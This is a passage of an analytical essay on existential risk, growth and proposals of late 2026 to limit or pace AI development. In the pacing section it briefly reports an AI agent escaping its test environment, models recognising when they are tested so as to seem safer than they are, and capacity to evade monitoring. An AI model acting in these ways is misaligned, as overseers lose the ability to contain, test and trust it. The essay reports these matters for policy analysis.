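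Faster growth may also fail to help if ideas become too hard to find. In the abstract of the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner warns that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly. Bloom and colleagues measured a fall in research productivity, so rapidly diminishing returns are a real possibility.

Another objection is that the dangerous period may still lie ahead. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a commenter argues that stagnation might be better if today's risk is low and the peak risk is very high. Suppose the present hazard is 0.01% a year and passing the peak adds a total hazard of 0.5, which means a 39% chance of extinction. A stagnant society would take 5,000 years to accumulate the same risk. Stagnation would therefore give better odds of surviving a thousand years than crossing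 the peak, but worse odds of surviving a million.

Speed also matters less if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. The first kind of danger is often called transition risk, and the second state risk. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may destroy civilisation. Drawing the same number of balls faster leaves the total risk unchanged if the risk per ball stays the same, but raises it if there is less time for precautions.

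A simple example combines the two kinds of risk. Suppose people will be safe after 100 more steps of progress, and they now take one step a year. Until then, they face a state risk of 0.1% a year. Each step also carries a transition risk, which is 0.05% at today's speed.

| Speed of progress | Time to reach safety | Survival if the risk per step is constant | Survival if the risk per step rises in proportion to speed |
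|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's | 1,000 years | 35% | 37% |
| Today's | 100 years | 86% | 86% |
| 10 times today's | 10 years | 94% | 60% |
| 100 times today's | 1 year | 95% | 0.7% |

If the risk per step is constant, the fastest path is the safest. If the risk per step rises with speed, survival is most likely at about 1.4 times today's speed, and runaway progress is nearly always fatal. Slow progress is dangerous in both cases because people spend a thousand years at a risky level.

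In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But in a passage from the paper that appears in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they accept that this rate may be finite when faster experimentation raises risk more than proportionately. Their work is a good argument against complacency about stagnation, but it does not show that survival requires runaway growth.

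### A singularity as the main danger

Some researchers think a singularity would itself be the greatest danger humanity faces. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 warning by leading AI researchers that people could irreversibly lose control of AI and that safety research is lagging. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, uses a 75% probability of such a loss over 18 months. That period runs from the full automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything.

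Nobody has measured this probability, and a permanent loss of control would not necessarily kill everyone. If we count such a loss as extinction, a 75% probability corresponds to a total hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. A plateau with a hazard of 0.1% a year would take nearly 1,400 years to reach the same total. If the singularity carried a 10% risk, the plateau would match it in about 105 years.

Avoiding a singularity therefore looks better over a few centuries if the AI risk is high, but worse over many thousands of years if the other hazards never fall. If those hazards instead start at 0.1% a year and fall by 1% each year, their total chance of causing extinction never exceeds 10%. A singularity with an extinction risk above 10% would then reduce humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely, even if it made the survivors perfectly safe.

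The danger also depends on what people do during the transition. In Gan's model, operating powerful AI carries a state risk, training stronger systems carries a transition risk, and safety research lowers both. Slowing down without doing that research only prolongs the state risk. In one calculation, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8% when the laboratory does much of its safety research first. The result depends on how productive the research is, which is also unknown. Gan notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic believes today's AI models have made safety research far more productive.

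Faster growth might also create dangers that wealth does not remove. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers cases in which the extinction hazard rises with consumption. In one, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount to it every year. If AI systems' goals were fixed before people recognised this danger, the systems might never act against it. These cases are assumptions about how risk could behave, not estimates, but they show that growth need not increase safety.

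Powerful AI could be dangerous even if its economic effects stayed modest. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks sooner, because breaking a single link can stop everything. An AI that was superhuman only at writing software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

A loss of productivity in one task can reduce output far more than a proportionate gain would raise it. In an economy with ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making one task ten times as productive raises output by about 10%, while making it a tenth as productive cuts output by 47%. Some serious risks from AI would therefore remain without a singularity, and slow economic growth would not mean that those risks were low.

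### Survival, a good future and the end of the Sun

Humanity could survive and still have a terrible future. *AI acceleration* describes what Ord calls a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control over their future without dying out. Either could follow a singularity, but a world in chains might also develop without one, since a permanent dictatorship does not obviously require runaway growth.

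The term "existential disaster" can make a singularity seem more necessary for survival than it is. Bostrom defines such a disaster as the destruction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or a permanent and drastic reduction of its potential. By this definition, a peaceful society that stayed near today's technology for a billion years might count as a disaster, even if nobody in it died early. An argument that humanity needs advanced technology to fulfil its potential therefore does not establish that humanity needs it to survive.

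People also disagree about what makes a future good. Baum and colleagues note that some ethical theories value the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, while others care about the average or about those who are worst off. On some views, the suffering of farm animals could make the world's total welfare today negative. Widdowson thinks a long period without major progress need not feel like a problem and could seem like a mature civilisation in a largely happy balance. But in his reading, the two earlier periods like this, in the Bronze Age and the classical era, ended in dark ages.

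The length of time also changes what survival requires. If natural extinction were the only danger, at a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have a 99.9% chance of surviving 1,000 years, a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 and a 32% chance of surviving a million. To last until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, people would also have to reduce the risk from natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, probably by spreading to other worlds.

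Even without a singularity, people would have plenty of time to learn how to settle another planet. It might take 100,000 years, which is long for a civilisation but very short compared with the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth may remain habitable. Even very slow progress could be fast enough, provided that it did not stop too early and that the risk from man-made hazards fell in the meantime.

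Widdowson asks whether progress on one planet might stop too early. When Europeans first arrived, the Americas had a smaller population and less advanced technology than the Old World, and Australia ranked below the Americas in both. The three territories rank in the same order by size, so Widdowson suggests that the size of an isolated territory limits how far its technology can develop. Three regions are too few to establish such a rule. Using models of long-term population growth, Widdowson concludes that the Earth is probably just large enough for people to settle space, but that the present slowdown could delay this by as much as a thousand years.

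## Could a society choose to stop short of a singularity?

Progress could also level off because people decide that further progress is not worth the danger. Unlike a natural ceiling, such as the one set by waste heat, a chosen limit lasts only while everyone who could break it accepts it. To stop short of a singularity, people would have to prefer safety to faster growth and be able to act together on that preference.

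### Why richer people may prefer safety

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, examines how a society should grow when some technologies save lives and others threaten them. Economists often write a person's well-being in a year as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where c is consumption, γ again measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and ū is a constant that sets the value of being alive. (If γ is 1, the last term becomes ln c.) The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is then

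v = u(c)/(c·u′(c))

The table starts from a v of 6, which Jones uses in later work on AI.

| γ | v today | v if consumption doubles | v if consumption rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 69 |

If γ is 1 or more, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* calls safety a luxury good for this reason.

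This does not yet mean that growth should slow, because safety also has diminishing returns. Suppose deaths fall in proportion to h^(−ε), where h is the amount of life-saving goods and services. The best ratio of spending on safety to spending on consumption is then proportional to c^(γ−1)/h^ε. If c and h grow together, this ratio keeps rising only if

γ > 1 + ε

When this condition holds, a society should keep moving workers and researchers from consumption to safety. Jones concludes that the best rate of consumption growth may be well below the feasible rate, and in some cases zero. Medicine and other protective technology could still advance quickly, so the argument supports a plateau in consumption more than one in technology. American health spending rose from about 5% of GDP in 1960 to about 18% recently, which fits the theory, although ageing and rising prices also contributed.

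In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) applies the same preferences to AI. In a simple version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world, and society can switch it off at any time. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as v is below 10%/1%, or 10.

| γ | When to stop | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | no limit | certain in the long run |
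| 1 | after 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | after 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | after 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

A modest change in γ can thus determine whether a society gambles its existence or stops within a few years. Jones finds that a society with a high γ would be cautious even about a singularity. With a γ of 2, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would not justify an extinction risk above one in seven. With a γ of 1, well-being has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certainty.

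Longer lives would justify more risk than higher consumption would. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years, people who cared only about the length of their own lives would accept a risk of immediate death of up to 50%. People who also cared about future generations would accept much less risk.

The model shows only what a society would want to do. It assumes that society can decide collectively, which *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* calls "a big if". A company that builds powerful AI keeps much of the profit but bears only a tiny share of the risk to humanity.

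### Technologies that people slowed or left unused

Human cloning is the clearest case of restraint by law and public opinion. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, a European treaty protocol prohibited the cloning of human beings, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United States never passed a federal ban. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported cloning monkeys by the same basic method, but 79 embryos placed in 21 females produced only two healthy animals. Nobody has shown that a cloned person exists, so the restraint has lasted almost thirty years, though poor results and weak demand have made it easier to keep. A single scientist, He Jiankui, broke a similar consensus against gene-edited babies, announcing the birth of twins in 2018. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

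Supersonic passenger flight ended mainly because of cost. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a great deal of fuel and only two airlines bought it. Public anger about sonic booms also led the United States to ban civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which removed many of the most profitable routes. No airline has offered supersonic flights since Concorde retired, but companies are developing new aircraft, and in 2025 an American presidential order directed the regulator to lift the ban.

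Nuclear power slowed for different reasons in different countries. American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Orders had begun to fall before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and costs rose, partly because of safety rules and public opposition. In Austria, voters narrowly rejected a finished plant in 1978. It never opened, and the ban that followed is still in force after 48 years. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 under a law that followed decades of protest. Meanwhile China kept building, and the world's reactors produced about as much electricity in 2024 as in 2006.

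These cases show that people do not always use whatever they can build. They are much weaker evidence that rival powers would give up a decisive advantage, because a country loses little by going without Concorde or cloned babies, and Germany could replace its reactors with other sources of power. The record for weapons is worse. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme for about two decades.

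### The proposals of late 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for limiting AI. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. A language model gives a probability p to each possible next word (or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p for the words that actually follow, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

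Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

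That is too harsh, since a limit that rises only after proof of safety could hold for a long time. But the proposal lacks what would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI did report pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent got out of its test environment.

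Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, welcomed the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but doubted that loss alone could support a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good answers. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's index of ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it is the weaker model.

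*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 has about the same loss as GPT-4o, which scores 127. If Anthropic's scale matches Epoch AI's, the 22-point gap between the two models equals about a year and a half of recent progress, which the proposed measure would not detect.

Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make their models' loss look worse, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models develop unintended goals. He would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

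In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming the measure: a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They still support a perplexity limit as a first standard, if a competent third party enforces it.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier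 model to improve later ones.

A compulsory wait sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's argument rules out a mathematical singularity, but growth could still be very fast. A 14-day wait allows 26 generations a year, and if each were 20% better than the last, AI would improve more than a hundredfold in that time.

Limiting the ability of AI systems would not necessarily limit economic growth. Companies could run more copies of a permitted system, and on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, enough cheap digital workers could make growth explosive by themselves. To prevent this, a society would also have to limit the number of copies or the work they do.

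Politicians have proposed both stricter and looser rules. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. According to the magazine Reason, it would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law, and in November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. His office describes a planned "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham's principle concerns who makes decisions and does not limit AI's capabilities.

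### Would competition break any limit?

The main objection to all these plans is that whoever ignores a limit gains an advantage, so nobody can keep to it without falling behind. Whether this is true depends on how dangerous the competitors think AI is. On Jones's scale with a γ of 2, extinction is worth 0, life today 6 and unlimited consumption 7. Suppose that two countries could race to build superintelligence, that the winner gets 7 and the loser 4, and that the risk of extinction is 20% if one country races and 25% if both do. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table shows the average result for one country.

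| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Race | 5.6 | 4.1 |

Each country does better by matching its rival, holding back if the rival holds back and racing if it races. A limit can therefore be stable, but only if each side is at least about 70% confident that the other is keeping it. If the risk from racing alone were 10%, a country would gain by racing even against a rival that held back (6.3 compared with 6.0), and the objection would be right. Experts still disagree widely about the danger after long discussion, so at least one important competitor may well believe the risk is low.

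Confidence is also harder to maintain with more competitors. With five independent rivals, a country would need to be about 93% sure of each to be 70% sure of them all. This is why the concentration of chip production matters. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. Governments could track these chips and cap the computing used for training. Amodei's answer to worries about China includes export controls and the current American lead, which he believes is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

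Controls on chips would become less effective over time. If AI efficiency kept rising 2.5-fold a year, a model that needs 10^27 operations to train today would need about a tenth as many after two and a half years and about a hundredth after five. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap on training compute, and eventually they would have to monitor fairly ordinary computers.

Inspectors could check research as well as chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own risk teams'. However, when METR assessed the company in October, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report.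 METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. A rival government would probably want more disclosure.

Shared interest helps only if companies act on it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic tries to lead on safety while racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do both. OpenAI has acknowledged the need for outside coordination. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki had earlier proposed an international organisation that could slow the most advanced AI development when necessary.

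### A temporary limit or a permanent one

Most of the companies' proposals would last only until safety improves. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point to the chance of extinction, so a delay of that length improves the odds of survival if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. People would also go without new medicines during the delay. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 60 million preventable deaths.

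Ending a temporary limit could be dangerous too. Larsen and colleagues warn of an "overhang", in which researchers keep finding better methods that companies are not yet allowed to use. If efficiency kept improving at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, two years of unused improvements would allow a sudden sixfold jump. Larsen and colleagues therefore prefer rules that also limit research into better methods, or that lift the limit gradually.

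It may also be hard to know when the risks are understood. In a *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so tests reveal less and less about how they would behave unsupervised. Models would then seem safer whether or not they were. If this is right, a society might lift a limit too early if it relied on test results, or never lift it if it required real proof of safety.

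A society that permanently stopped short of a singularity might lose little of the well-being that comes from consumption. With a γ of 2, doubling consumption raises well-being from 6 to 6.5, which is half of the gain that infinite consumption could bring. On Philippon's linear trend, American output per hour would double in about 75 years without a singularity. With a γ of 1, however, well-being rises without limit as consumption grows, so the loss from stopping has no upper limit either. The loss in health could also be large, because each extra year of life is worth as much as the last.

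Enforcing a limit would be the harder part. A limit with a 1% chance of failing each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. The American ban on supersonic flight over land was 52 years old when the president ordered the regulator to lift it, and it was the oldest of the restraints on cloning, supersonic flight and nuclear power described above. As training became cheaper, governments would need closer surveillance to prevent violations, and that surveillance could lead to the permanent tyranny that Ord calls a "world in chains".
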